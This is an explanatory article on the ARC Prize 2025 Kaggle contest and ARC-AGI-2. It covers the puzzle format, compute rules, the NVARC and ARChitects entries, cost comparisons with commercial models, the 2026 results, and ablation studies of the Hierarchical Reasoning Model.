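# ARC Prize 2025: the Kaggle results on ARC-AGI-2 and the small-model entries

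## The 2025 contest: puzzles, computing limits and results

ARC Prize 2025 was an open contest in which teams wrote software to solve visual puzzles that neither they nor their programs had seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the puzzles, ran it from 26 March to 3 November 2025 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle is a handful of coloured grids with an unstated rule, which people without training can usually work out in a few minutes. The programs of early 2025 almost never could. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the program that had won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first edition, scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November a team called NVARC had reached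 24.03% and won. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% on the same benchmark, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

### What a task looks like

A task consists of two or more demonstration pairs (typically three) and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid together with its correct output grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a program receives as the digits 0 to 9. Here is an invented task, much easier than the real ones, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green:

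```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test input
2 0 0      2 0 0       0 0 0      0 0 0       0 0 0 0
0 0 0  ->  2 0 0       0 1 0  ->  0 1 0       0 0 3 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      2 0 0       0 0 0      0 1 0       0 0 0 0


0 0 0 0
```

The first pair fits at least two rules, "colour the whole column" and "let the colour run down to the bottom edge". The second pair rules out "colour the whole column", because the cell above the blue one stays black. So the answer is a 4 by 4 grid with green in the third column from the second row down. The program's answer is correct only if the grid size and all sixteen cells are right.

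It gets two attempts at each test input, and one correct attempt is enough. ARC Prize allows the second attempt mainly because some tasks are ambiguous. If the test grid above also had a yellow cell under the green one, the demonstrations would not show which colour takes precedence, and two attempts would cover both possibilities.

About a third of tasks have more than one test input, and entries can earn partial credit on these. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) made 189 runs on the hidden tasks and inferred from the results that the score is the average, over tasks, of the fraction of test inputs answered correctly. With 120 tasks, one fully solved task is worth 0.83 points.

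ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver must stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. The foundation tested its candidate tasks on 407 paid participants and kept a task for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it. Participants succeeded in 66% of their attempts at a test input.

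### Four sets of tasks

ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different sets of tasks, and the names invite confusion.

| Set | Tasks | Who has seen them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,000 | Everyone | Developing and training programs |
| Public evaluation set | 120 | Everyone | Scores that developers measure themselves |
| Semi-private set | 120 | Unpublished, but commercial models have received them as prompts | Kaggle's public leaderboard during the contest; ARC Prize's tests of commercial models |
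| Private set | 120 | No third party | Final ranking and prizes |

The "public leaderboard" reports scores on the semi-private set. ARC Prize withheld the private scores until the contest closed because live feedback had leaked information about the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Four contests had used the same 100 hidden tasks, and the foundation estimates that they revealed about 10,000 scores, each giving a small hint about the tasks' contents. The three evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 should be about equally hard, since average human accuracy differs between them by at most one percentage point.

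Sources disagree about the size of the training set. *ARC Prize 2025*, the contest's technical report by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), lists 400 training tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1, whose own training set had 400 tasks. ARC Prize listed 1,000 at the launch, and Nguyen and Trinh, who trained models on the published files, also count 1,000, of which 767 were already in ARC-AGI-1.

### Test-time training, augmentation and refinement loops

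In most AI models, the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's output, stay fixed after training. Test-time training adjusts them again for each task. For the invented task above, the program would first adjust the weights until the model predicted the two demonstration outputs from their inputs. It would then answer the test input and discard the adjustments before the next task.

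Two or three pairs are very little to learn from, so programs create more by augmentation, which means rotating, mirroring or recolouring all the grids of a task in the same way. After a quarter turn, the colour in the example runs sideways instead of down, but it still runs from a cell to the edge, so the underlying rule stays the same. The program that NVARC released trains on 128 versions of each task, made by combining eight orientations with sixteen recolourings.

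"Refinement loop", which ARC Prize chose as the theme of the year, is a broader term for any procedure that repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. The candidate can be an answer grid, Python code, a rule in plain English or a set of weights. Test-time training therefore counts as a refinement loop, with the model's errors on the demonstration pairs as the feedback.

Feedback on code is especially simple to get by running it on the demonstration inputs and comparing the results. Code can pass this check and still be wrong, as "colour the whole column" does on the first pair above. Nguyen and Trinh had a 2026 reasoning model write programs for the public evaluation tasks. Of the 98 programs that reproduced every demonstration, 76 also gave the right answer to the test input.

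### Rules and budget

Teams handed in code, and Kaggle ran it on a machine with four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors (GPUs) for at most twelve hours and without internet access. Each run had to cover 240 tasks, the 120 semi-private and the 120 private. The internet ban kept the tasks from leaking and stopped entries from sending the puzzles to a commercial model such as Claude or GPT.

ARC Prize valued the computing at about $50 per run, or about $0.21 for each of the 240 tasks. Each run had four GPUs for twelve hours, a total of 48 GPU-hours. That allows 720 GPU-seconds per task, or three minutes with all four GPUs working on the same puzzle. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives a limit of $0.42 per task, which matches $50 spread over 120 tasks, half the number in a run.

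The time limit was tight. Nguyen and Trinh timed NVARC's released program at 517 to 1,371 seconds per task on one L4, of which test-time training took 193 to 870. The NVARC team consisted of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. According to NVIDIA, methods in which a large model reasons at length before answering did not fit within the time limit. The team did that work in the months before the run, when no limit applied.

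The $700,000 Grand Prize was for entries that reached 85% on the private set, and up to five teams could share it. Another $50,000 went to the five best scores, whether or not they reached 85%. Teams had to put their own code into the public domain to win any prize, and in 2025 they had to do so before learning their private score. In 2024, the team MindsAI got the highest private score, 55.5%, but was not eligible for a prize because it did not publish its program.

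### Results

In all, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Nobody came near 85%, and the Grand Prize went unclaimed that year.

| Place | Team | Prize | Private set | Public leaderboard (semi-private set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | $25,000 | 24.03% | 27.64% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | $10,000 | 16.53% | 16.94% |
| 3 | MindsAI | $5,000 | 12.64% | 15.42% |
| 4 | Lonnie | $5,000 | 6.67% | not known |
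| 5 | G. Barbadillo | $5,000 | 6.53% | 11.94% |

The private scores are official. NVARC's leaderboard score comes from NVIDIA, and the other three come from an undated leaderboard that ARC Prize published before the final ranking, so they may not come from exactly the same versions of the programs as the private scores. Giotto.ai led that earlier leaderboard with 27.08% but is not on the list of winners. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) credits Giotto.ai's score to a model of only 200 million parameters (weights).

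Sources often mix up private and semi-private scores. ARC Prize's winners page lists MindsAI at 12.6% in the ranking but 15.42% in the description further down, and a later version of NVIDIA's announcement gives 24.03% as NVARC's score on the public leaderboard.

The scores are also less precise than their two decimals suggest. If the 120 private tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the foundation might have written, and each is simply passed or failed, then the score of a program that solves 24% of such tasks has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 120) ≈ 0.039, or about 4 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 32%. NVARC's lead of 7.5 points over the ARChitects would be less than two standard errors if the teams had faced separate samples. They faced the same tasks, which probably makes the lead more secure, but how much more depends on which tasks each program solved.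 The gap between fourth and fifth place is a sixth of one task, and both scores are just above 5%, the level below which Chollet and colleagues, in the benchmark paper, treat ARC-AGI-2 results as noise.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the programs themselves, because test-time training involves random choices and the same program scores differently on the same tasks each time it runs. Nguyen and Trinh repeated nine configurations based on NVARC's released model, 27 runs in total, and found a standard deviation of 1.94 points (95% interval 1.46 to 2.87). Four runs of the released model itself, without further training, happened to be closer together, between 28.47% and 29.86%.

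Run-to-run variation may also help explain why all four teams with known scores on both sets did worse on the private one, Barbadillo by more than 5 points. Teams saw their semi-private score after every submission, so they could tune their programs to it and keep the luckiest run. With a standard deviation of 1.94 points, the best of five runs of the same program beats the average by about 2.3 points. The private puzzles are unlikely to have been harder, because the foundation matched the two sets closely.

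### Prices in December 2025

When ARC Prize (2025) published its analysis of the results, commercial models were already much more accurate than the Kaggle winners, but they also cost much more per task. Cost per task here is the cost of the computing needed to run the solver, divided by the number of tasks. Dividing that by the score gives the cost per solved task.

| System | Score | Task set | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
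|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | Semi-private | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 45% | Semi-private | $77.16 | $171 |
| Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private | about $30 | about $56 |

The Deep Think figures are from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq, a small AI company, built a refinement loop around Google's ordinary Gemini 3 Pro that beat Deep Think for less than half the price. The gain in accuracy was still expensive. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro alone, the loop solved 23 more tasks per hundred and cost about $29 more per task attempted, or roughly $130 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize put the cost of its human testers at $17 per task, most of it the fee for showing up.

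NVARC's $0.20 per task is best read as a share of the fixed budget, because ARC Prize lists the same price for all five winning entries, regardless of score. Using NVARC's semi-private score of 27.64% lowers its cost per solved task from $0.83 to $0.72, so the difference in task sets has little effect on the ranking by price.

Training costs are a bigger omission. The prices leave out what NVARC spent beforehand on producing data and training its model. They also leave out what Google and Anthropic spent on theirs, though the two companies' commercial prices presumably recover some of that spending.

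ARC puzzles in the training data may also have raised the commercial models' scores. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model matched digits to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but said it did not know precisely how much that had raised the scores.

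## The two highest-scoring entries: NVARC and the ARChitects

NVARC and the ARChitects both started from the ARChitects' 2024 program. Chollet and colleagues found that it scored 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.5% on the new puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC kept the program's design and trained a much better model for it. The ARChitects improved the program until August 2025, then switched to a different kind of model.

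### The 2024 method

The ARChitects are Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann. Their 2024 program turns the grids into text, and a language model writes the answer one cell at a time. At each cell the model gives every colour a probability, and the probability of a complete grid is the product of the probabilities of the colours in its cells.

Because one wrong cell spoils the answer, the program searches depth-first instead of always taking the most likely colour, which would be faster. It follows one continuation to the end, then goes back to the last cell where another colour was plausible and tries that one. It drops any branch whose probability falls below a cutoff, which was 17% in 2024. Because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, no more than five complete grids can pass. The cutoff is very hard to meet for large grids. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, so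 the model must give each cell a probability of about 0.17^(1/400) ≈ 99.6% on average. A model rarely manages that on an unfamiliar puzzle, which is presumably one reason test-time training helps.

To choose among the candidates, the program rotates, mirrors and recolours the whole puzzle and computes each candidate's probability in every version. It then multiplies these probabilities, a method known as a product of experts, because the correct answer should be plausible in every version. A grid with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.125, while a grid with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.081.

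In 2025 the team trained its 8-billion-parameter model for longer and on more data, and ran test-time training separately for each task. It also made the search 4.7 times faster by guessing the next 16 to 32 tokens at once and checking them with the model. The team used the time saved to lower the cutoff to 7%, which allows up to 14 grids through, and to rank candidates using 32 versions of the puzzle instead of 8. On 11 August this program reached 16.94% on the public leaderboard.

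### NVARC, step by step

NVARC's code repository has three parts: a pipeline for making puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 program, and an improved version of another researcher's very small network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

Over the months before the final run, the team used open language models to write new puzzles in stages, as text and as code that generates the grids. This produced about 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which the team expanded to 3.2 million by augmentation.

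NVARC then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens: the ten colours, a line break and a few markers. It can therefore write little except grids, whereas a normal language model chooses among many thousands of word fragments at every step. Nguyen and Trinh, who examined the released program, put the synthetic share of its training data at about 90%.

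During the contest run, the program does its test-time training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The program replaces each large weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A, two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 256. For a 2,500 by 2,500 matrix, it trains 1.28 million numbers instead of 6.25 million.

The search works as in the ARChitects' program, with a cutoff of 20%. It runs on 16 versions of each test input, so it can collect at most 80 candidates. Each candidate's score is the number of times the search found it, minus its average negative log-likelihood under eight new versions. The negative log-likelihood is 0 when the model gives a grid a probability of 1, and rises as the probability falls. A grid found ten times with an average of 0.5 scores 9.5, while one found four times with an average of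 0.1 scores 3.9. The two highest-scoring candidates become the two attempts.

ARC Prize (2025) describes the winning entry as an ensemble of this model and TRM-based components, but TRM probably contributed little to the score. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released Qwen3 program three times without TRM and averaged 29.12%, more than NVARC's 27.64% during the contest. The released model may be better than the one in the contest entry, so these runs do not completely rule out that TRM helped.

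Test-time training and search matter far more. When Nguyen and Trinh removed both and had a larger model choose among sampled answers, the score fell to 10.42%. That was a single run, and it doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the training and how much from removing the search.

After the contest, the released model scored 29.72%. This appears to be a leaderboard score, so it should be compared with the earlier 27.64% rather than the official 24.03%. By that comparison, the model improved by about 2 points, roughly the amount the same program's score varies between runs.

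### The ARChitects' diffusion model

In the summer of 2025, the ARChitects concluded that writing cells in a fixed order would not work for some puzzles. Their model had trouble with diagonal lines, simulating a process, and fitting pieces together, where a solver may have to try something and undo it. A model that writes cell by cell cannot change a cell it has already written.

The ARChitects moved to LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model learns by filling in randomly hidden parts of a text, so it can work on all cells of a grid at once. Language models normally number tokens in a single sequence, which puts vertically adjacent cells in a 30-column grid at least 30 positions apart. The team instead gave each cell a two-dimensional position code that also covers directions such as diagonals.

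Fine-tuning took 39 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or 312 GPU-hours, compared with 48 GPU-hours on slower GPUs for a whole contest run. During that run, the program trained the model for another 128 steps on each task, using a different augmentation at each step.

A masked-diffusion model usually produces an answer by starting with every cell hidden, proposing colours, hiding some of the cells again and repeating. If the model gives a cell a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being green, the next round starts with that cell either red or hidden, and the information about green is lost.

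Soft-masking, which the team found five days before the deadline, keeps that information. Inside the model every token is a vector (a list of numbers), and vectors can be mixed. The program feeds back 0.6 × red + 0.4 × green, and then adds the vector of the "hidden" token on top. In general, the new input for cell i is

x_i = Σ_c p_i(c) · e_c + e_mask

where p_i(c) is the probability of colour c from the previous round, e_c is the vector for that colour and e_mask is the vector for a hidden cell. In training, the model had only seen the mask where something needed filling in. Adding it to every cell seems to make the model revise the entire grid while it still has its previous guess to work from.

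The final program did this 102 times per puzzle, in two rounds of 51 that each started from a fully hidden grid. It used a new augmentation at every step. On hard puzzles the model tended to flip between several answers, so the program counted how often each grid came up and submitted the two most frequent. The team had no time left to train the model on its own mixed outputs, and the program had to rescale them at each step to keep the process stable.

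### Why the ARChitects scored less than they expected

A masked-diffusion model must be given the number of cells to fill, so the team trained a second LLaDA model to predict the size of the output grid. On the public evaluation tasks, the main model solved about 30.5% when given the correct size, and the second model predicted the size correctly about 85% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected score of about 26%. The best submission scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard, and the official private score was 16.53%.

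The team suspects some overfitting to the public evaluation tasks. They kept these tasks out of the training data for this measurement, but could still have chosen methods and settings that happened to suit the tasks. Multiplying the two percentages also assumes that size errors are as common on puzzles the main model can solve as on the rest. If size errors mostly occur on puzzles the main model would fail anyway, the prediction should have been higher than 26%, and the shortfall is larger than it looks.

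The 4.3-point leaderboard gap could be due to chance, since the difference between two scores of this size has a standard error of 5 to 6 points with 120 tasks in each set. The private score is harder to explain by chance because it is 9.4 points below the prediction, or almost two standard errors. The 21.67% was probably a lucky score, since it was the best of up to 17 submissions with the diffusion model.

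The diffusion program scored 4.7 points higher on the leaderboard than the August program. The August program has no private score to compare with the diffusion program's 16.53%, so it is unclear how much the switch gained.

The ARChitects had also tried synthetic data. They trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to write code for screens resembling old Atari games, and used a second model to check whether the pictures looked right. Turning these screens into sensible puzzles was hard. Only one in every 50 to 100 results seemed new and interesting to the team, and a hand-picked set of 150 tasks did not help enough for them to continue. NVARC had almost 700 times as many puzzles, so this failure is weak evidence of how the same idea would perform at scale.

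### Third to fifth place

MindsAI came third with heavily engineered test-time training. It combined answers from many augmented versions of each puzzle and used tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the program splits the grid text into tokens. Lonnie came fourth and, like the other winners, released code and a paper. Guillermo Barbadillo, in fifth place, combined search with learning, and ARC Prize gave his paper on the entry an honourable mention.

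### Did synthetic puzzles win the contest?

NVIDIA credits NVARC's win to synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering. A comparison with the ARChitects' August program gives some support to the role of synthetic data. The ARChitects had a model twice as large, a wider search and four times as many versions for ranking, and they also trained on each task separately, but they scored 16.94% against NVARC's 27.64%. That suggests NVARC's advantage came mostly from what its model had learned beforehand. But NVARC also started from a newer model, Qwen3, and the ARChitects' training data included machine-generated puzzles from other researchers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of NVARC's puzzles.

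In November 2026 Nguyen and Trinh tried to improve the released NVARC model by training it further on real and synthetic tasks. All scores here are on the semi-private set.

| Version of the model | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released model | 4 | 28.96% |
| Further training on 1,920 real tasks | 22 | 31.72% |
| The same, with better scheduling on the GPUs | 5 | 33.06% |
| Real-task model, trained further with 25% synthetic tasks | 1 | 29.31% |
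| Released model, trained on real tasks and 95,993 synthetic ones | 1 | 28.61% |
| Released model, trained mainly on 36,000 synthetic tasks of balanced grid sizes | 2 | 26.88% |

The 1,920 real tasks clearly helped, though only 1,147 of them are distinct. The better scheduling, mainly starting with the tasks that needed the least compute and giving hard ones more time, added another 1.3 points, which Nguyen and Trinh consider within the normal variation between runs.

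None of the synthetic tasks helped the model solve real puzzles, although Nguyen and Trinh had built their main collection carefully. It has 12,000 rules that each behave differently on a set of test grids, and none of its tasks can be solved by any of 12 simple shortcuts. After training on the tasks with balanced grid sizes, the model's accuracy on new tasks of the same kind rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on a sample of real evaluation tasks its correct answers went from 9 to 8 out of 47.

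This is weak evidence against NVARC's own synthetic data, because these experiments all started from a model already trained on it. They measure the effect of adding a different kind of synthetic data. Measuring what NVARC's puzzles contributed would require training the same Qwen3 model without them.

Language models wrote NVARC's puzzles, while Nguyen and Trinh's program assembled rules from a fixed list of operations. In their main collection, the output has the same dimensions as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The typical input has about twice as many cells as a real one, and every input has a colour key in its border. Each synthetic task applies a single rule whose steps always come in the same order, whereas real tasks often combine several interacting rules.

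Another attempt to build on NVARC used no additional training. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined it with AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules without a neural network. AlexNot alone solves 13.33% of the public evaluation set with 30 seconds of CPU time per task. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, and Case and Danger take this as a sign that the two approaches work better together. That score is 2.6 points above the average of NVARC's released model, or about 1.3 times the run-to-run standard deviation, so I would want to see more runs before believing their conclusion.

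### The 2026 contest

None of these additions to NVARC came close to what other teams achieved in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, according to Faisal. Tufa Labs, whose name MindsAI had competed under in 2025, came second. The four teams above 85% shared a $150,000 bonus. Chen also received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported. The foundation had promised that prize to the best team whatever its score because 2026 was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains.

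The computer and the time limit in 2026 were the same as in 2025, but teams could now use models that reason at length, which had been too slow for NVARC. Much better open models of this kind were available, and teams had learned to run them within the limits.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system runs several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open model, as independent agents. Each agent writes programs that transform the input grid into the output grid and tests them in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers.

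Fitting the model into the machine's memory took a lot of work. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion parameters, Nguyen and Trinh as 125 billion. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 250 to 352 gigabytes, but the four GPUs have 96 gigabytes between them. The model is a mixture of experts, so it consists largely of small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Frieder removed some of these experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. At three bits, even the full model would need only 47 to 66 gigabytes. The remaining memory holds the text the agents are working on.

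Nguyen and Trinh used the same model on the same hardware, and they also removed experts and gave the model a tool for checking programs. Their best score was 56.67%. The 30-point difference shows how much the score depends on the rest of the system. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training, but does not break down which parts of the system made the difference.

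Nguyen and Trinh raised the semi-private score of a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it. The four GPUs can generate about 62,000 tokens per test input within the time limit. In a test on public tasks with a cap of 64,000 tokens per attempt, about half the attempts reached the cap, and the program then forced the model to answer. Only 14 of these 168 forced answers were correct. To improve the score, Nguyen and Trinh managed the time better, checked answers with programs and trained the model on its own correct reasoning.

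### Engineering or science?

In its December 2025 analysis, ARC Prize said it believed that engineering was now the main obstacle to the accuracy needed for the Grand Prize, while closing the efficiency gap still required science and new ideas.

The first half has held up well. Within a year, the best private score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% on an unchanged computer, and the one top system described above combines many engineering measures. The contestants also relied on a stronger open model trained by others, and whether that counts as engineering is debatable. Commercial models improved over the same period. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% in November 2026, which puts the best Kaggle entry a few points behind them.

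Whether the second half was right depends on what efficiency means. If it means the price of a solved puzzle, engineering closed much of that gap too. At the $0.20 per task that ARC Prize listed for the 2025 winners, Chen's program would cost about $0.22 per solved task, compared with $0.83 for NVARC. But ARC Prize also meant how efficiently a system adapts to something new. The contest does not measure that, because its budget excludes the data and computing that went into the model beforehand.

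## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and ARC Prize's test of it

NVARC and the ARChitects built on large language models that other organisations had trained. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) starts from random weights and learns only from ARC-style puzzles. It has 27 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than NVARC's model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that it scored 40.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. ARC Prize quotes HRM's score as 41%.

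Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore. They credited the result to a hierarchy inspired by the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. As evidence for the parallel with the brain, they estimated the number of independent directions in which each module's internal state varies while HRM solves Sudokus. They found about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference between modules. The team calls this evidence correlational, and it doesn't establish whether the hierarchy helps the model solve puzzles.

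### How HRM produces an answer

HRM receives one input grid and a puzzle identifier, which is a learned code for the grid's task and augmentation. It does not receive the demonstration pairs. For the invented task in the first section, it would get the 4 by 4 grid with the green cell and a code meaning "this task, not rotated, original colours". The rule that the colour runs down to the bottom edge must already be stored in the code and the weights.

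The model keeps two internal states, z_L for the fast module and z_H for the slow one, and works as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, while the slow state stays fixed: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), where x is the input with its identifier.
2. The slow module updates its state once: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2, then reads a complete output grid from z_H.
4. It also computes two numbers from z_H, one for stopping and one for continuing. This is the halt signal.
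5. If it continues, it keeps both states and starts again at step 1, for up to 16 passes in total.

The repetition in step 5 is the outer loop. It carries over the model's pair of internal states, not the finished grid, though it is often described as feeding the prediction back into the model. Both modules are transformers, the type of network used in language models. One pass calls them six times, as Jolicoeur-Martineau explains in *Less is More* (2025).

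During training, the program compares the predicted grid with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. It traces the error back only through the last update of each module, which saves a lot of memory. The halt signal is trained to predict whether the current grid is correct. In the released code it matters only in training, because HRM almost always runs the maximum number of passes when it answers a puzzle, as Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) pointed out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

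Finally, HRM solves up to 1,000 augmented versions of the test input, undoes the augmentation in each answer and submits the two most common grids.

### Scores and costs on hidden tasks

The paper attracted millions of views online, and ARC Prize tested the model on its semi-private sets. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, gives these results:

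| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Running time | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | 32% | 9 h 16 min | $148.50 | $1.48 | $4.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 2% | 12 h 35 min | $201 | $1.68 | about $84 |

The $84 figure is rough because 2% of 120 tasks is only two or three. The cost per solved task would be $67 with three solved and $100 with two, both far above NVARC's $0.83.

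These prices include all of HRM's training, although a 27-million-parameter model is cheap to run. HRM has no identifier for a hidden task until it has trained on that task's demonstration pairs, so ARC Prize had to train the model and collect its answers in the same run. The comparison with NVARC is unfair to HRM because NVARC's price leaves out months of preparation. The HRM team told ARC Prize that they were working on separating training from answering so they could enter the Kaggle contest. With this design, they could move only part of the training out of the run, since the model would still have to learn the hidden tasks.

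The drop from 41% to 32% on ARC-AGI-1 is not strong evidence of overfitting. ARC Prize had never matched the difficulty of the two sets, and it considers a 9-point drop on the high side of normal variation. A badly overfitted model might have scored 10% or less.

Sapient had claimed 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in a July 2025 announcement, which Electronics Media published as *Sapient Intelligence Open-Sources Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. The difference between 5% and 2% is three or four tasks, which could easily be chance. ARC Prize does not regard 2% as meaningful progress.

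### Does the hierarchy matter?

ARC Prize also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led the experiments, which used the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1.

To test the hierarchy, ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level with a single pass. HRM was ahead with more passes, but its lead shrank as the number of passes grew further.

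When ARC Prize changed only the hierarchy, most of HRM's advantage disappeared. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who reported that HRM more than doubled the score of a transformer of the same size, but their comparison also changed whether the model made repeated passes with a halt signal.

ARC Prize gave the transformer as many parameters as HRM but less compute, and it did not tune the transformer's training settings. Both choices probably favoured HRM, so a fairer test might well have shown a smaller gap. But HRM's own score fell when ARC Prize either raised or lowered the number of fast and slow updates in its modules, so it is not obvious that more compute would have helped the transformer catch up.

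Results on Sudoku also suggest that HRM's two-module design adds little. Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. The simplified model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a transformer with a single state, applied 16 times, solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. Models that made only one pass did much worse.

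Rodrigues and Kang also showed that HRM does use its two states differently, though not in the same way on every task. In Sudoku, the slow state holds most of the developing solution. In mazes, the fast state does. When they replaced the fast state with one from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onward, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step. These results do not fit well with a fixed division into a planner and a worker.

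Sapient does not appear to have published a direct rebuttal. Its co-founder William Chen looked back on the June result in Oneindia's *Michigan Innovators William Chen And Guan Wang Lead AI Revolution* and attributed the model's "reasoning depth" to the change in architecture. The closest thing to a technical answer is *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), which applied a modified HRM to language and compared it with other designs at nearly equal training compute, the control missing from ARC Prize's test.

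On DROP, a test of reading comprehension that often requires arithmetic, their 1-billion-parameter model scored 82.2%. A looped transformer of the same size scored 76.2%, and an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer scored 77.0%. The looped transformer is the important comparison because it also repeats its computation but lacks the two modules. RINS, another recurrent design, came closer at 79.9%.

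These results are a reason to think that the hierarchy can help in language models. They are weak evidence that it contributed to the ARC score, because the 2026 model has a different normalisation scheme, traces errors back through more steps and learns from 40 billion tokens of questions and answers. Settling that question would require comparing the hierarchical model with a tuned transformer on ARC, using equal compute.

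### What the outer loop does

The outer loop made a much bigger difference. When ARC Prize allowed two passes instead of one, the score rose by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. The halt signal saved computation but added little to the score. A model that used it in training scored within a few points of one that always made 16 passes.

ARC Prize then separated the loop's effect on training from its effect on answering. It trained a model with up to 16 passes and made it answer after only one, with no refinement. This model scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one pass. If the one-pass model scores about 20% and the full model about 41%, the other 15 passes at answering time can add only 5 or 6 points. The loop therefore helps mainly during training.

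Ge and colleagues offer a possible explanation by comparing HRM's training to that of a diffusion model, which learns to recover a clean picture from versions with different amounts of noise. HRM similarly learns to reach the correct answer from its own unfinished states. Each pass trains the model to go all the way to the answer, so a well-trained model may need very few passes.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the model's error falls smoothly from pass to pass when averaged over many Sudoku puzzles. On a typical hard puzzle, however, the error stays level for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once. Sometimes the model settles on a wrong answer and never leaves it.

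It can also fail on very easy puzzles, even one with a single empty cell, because it was trained only on hard ones. On puzzles missing only a row or a cell, it kept a correct answer stable only about 75% of the time. Voting over the model's answers to nine copies of each puzzle, with the digits relabelled, raised its accuracy on hard Sudokus from 54.5% to 73.2%. Ren and Liu conclude that the loop works more like repeated guessing than gradual reasoning.

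ARC puzzles may differ from Sudoku. In HRM's intermediate grids, Wang and colleagues saw small, steady improvements on ARC tasks but frequent backtracking on Sudoku. ARC Prize also found that voting over many versions had only a limited effect on ARC.

### Training on the evaluation tasks

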